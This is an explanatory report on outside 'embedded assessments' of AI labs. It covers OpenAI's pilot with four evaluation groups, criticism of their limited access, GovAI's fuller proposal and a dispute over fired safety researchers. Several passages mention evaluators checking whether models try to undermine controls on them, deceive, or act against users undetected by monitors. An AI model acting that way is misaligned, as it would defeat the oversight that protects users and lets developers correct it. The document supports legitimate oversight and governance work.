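An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators access to a company's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part:

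- Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that it will have six people inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has provisionally agreed to test its monitors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
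- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

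OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, but an employee with something awkward to report might well keep quiet if the company has to know about the conversation.

The rules on publication are better in some respects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but it can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessors establish it independently, but it can report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm.

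Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and noted that OpenAI had undertaken it voluntarily, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4, Apollo Research was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

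The choice of what outsiders examine creates another gap. OpenAI's largest training run deserves close attention, but no sensible scheme would have put it under light oversight, so examining it doesn't test the threshold. The cyber evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack had looked routine, which is why outsiders also need to examine some of the work that the company considers unimportant.

### What GovAI recommends

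GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, had published a more ambitious design two months earlier. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that assessors have the same access as employees who do similar work. It also recommends that companies be required to give a specific reason for refusing a request for information.

The assessments would cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. They would run continuously, because assessors can't tell from a short visit whether a company's fixes will still work several months later. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and control the text. The company could redact only sensitive information, and the assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

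The proposal also addresses the assessors' lack of standing. A named senior employee would have to respond to their findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. The company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and later report its progress. As this process matured, the most serious concerns could go to a government body if the company had not dealt with them.

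Assessors with such access may see trade secrets unrelated to their work, and what they find may expose the company to lawsuits. They also take up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they work for a competitor. Banks and nuclear plants already have on-site inspectors, so these problems are probably manageable, though the earlier assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI were too short and narrow to prove it.

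Larkfield is too small to host a permanent team of assessors, but it could give one outside specialist the full list of uses for a week each quarter. The specialist would choose ten uses under light oversight and examine them without telling the owners in advance. GovAI's paper includes unannounced visits among its options, and they would give owners no time to tidy up their permissions.

### When an insider talks to an outsider

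Outside assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

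The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter says he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also fear that how the company communicated about the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

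OpenAI has not said exactly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets carelessly, but it can also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of a critic. In either case, other employees may become more cautious because they can't tell what is safe to say.

Before the assessor arrives, Larkfield can reduce this uncertainty by writing down what staff may tell the assessor and naming someone who can answer questions about doubtful cases the same day. If a manager later wants to discipline an employee over what they told the assessor, a board committee should decide the case, because the manager may be responsible for the use the employee criticised.
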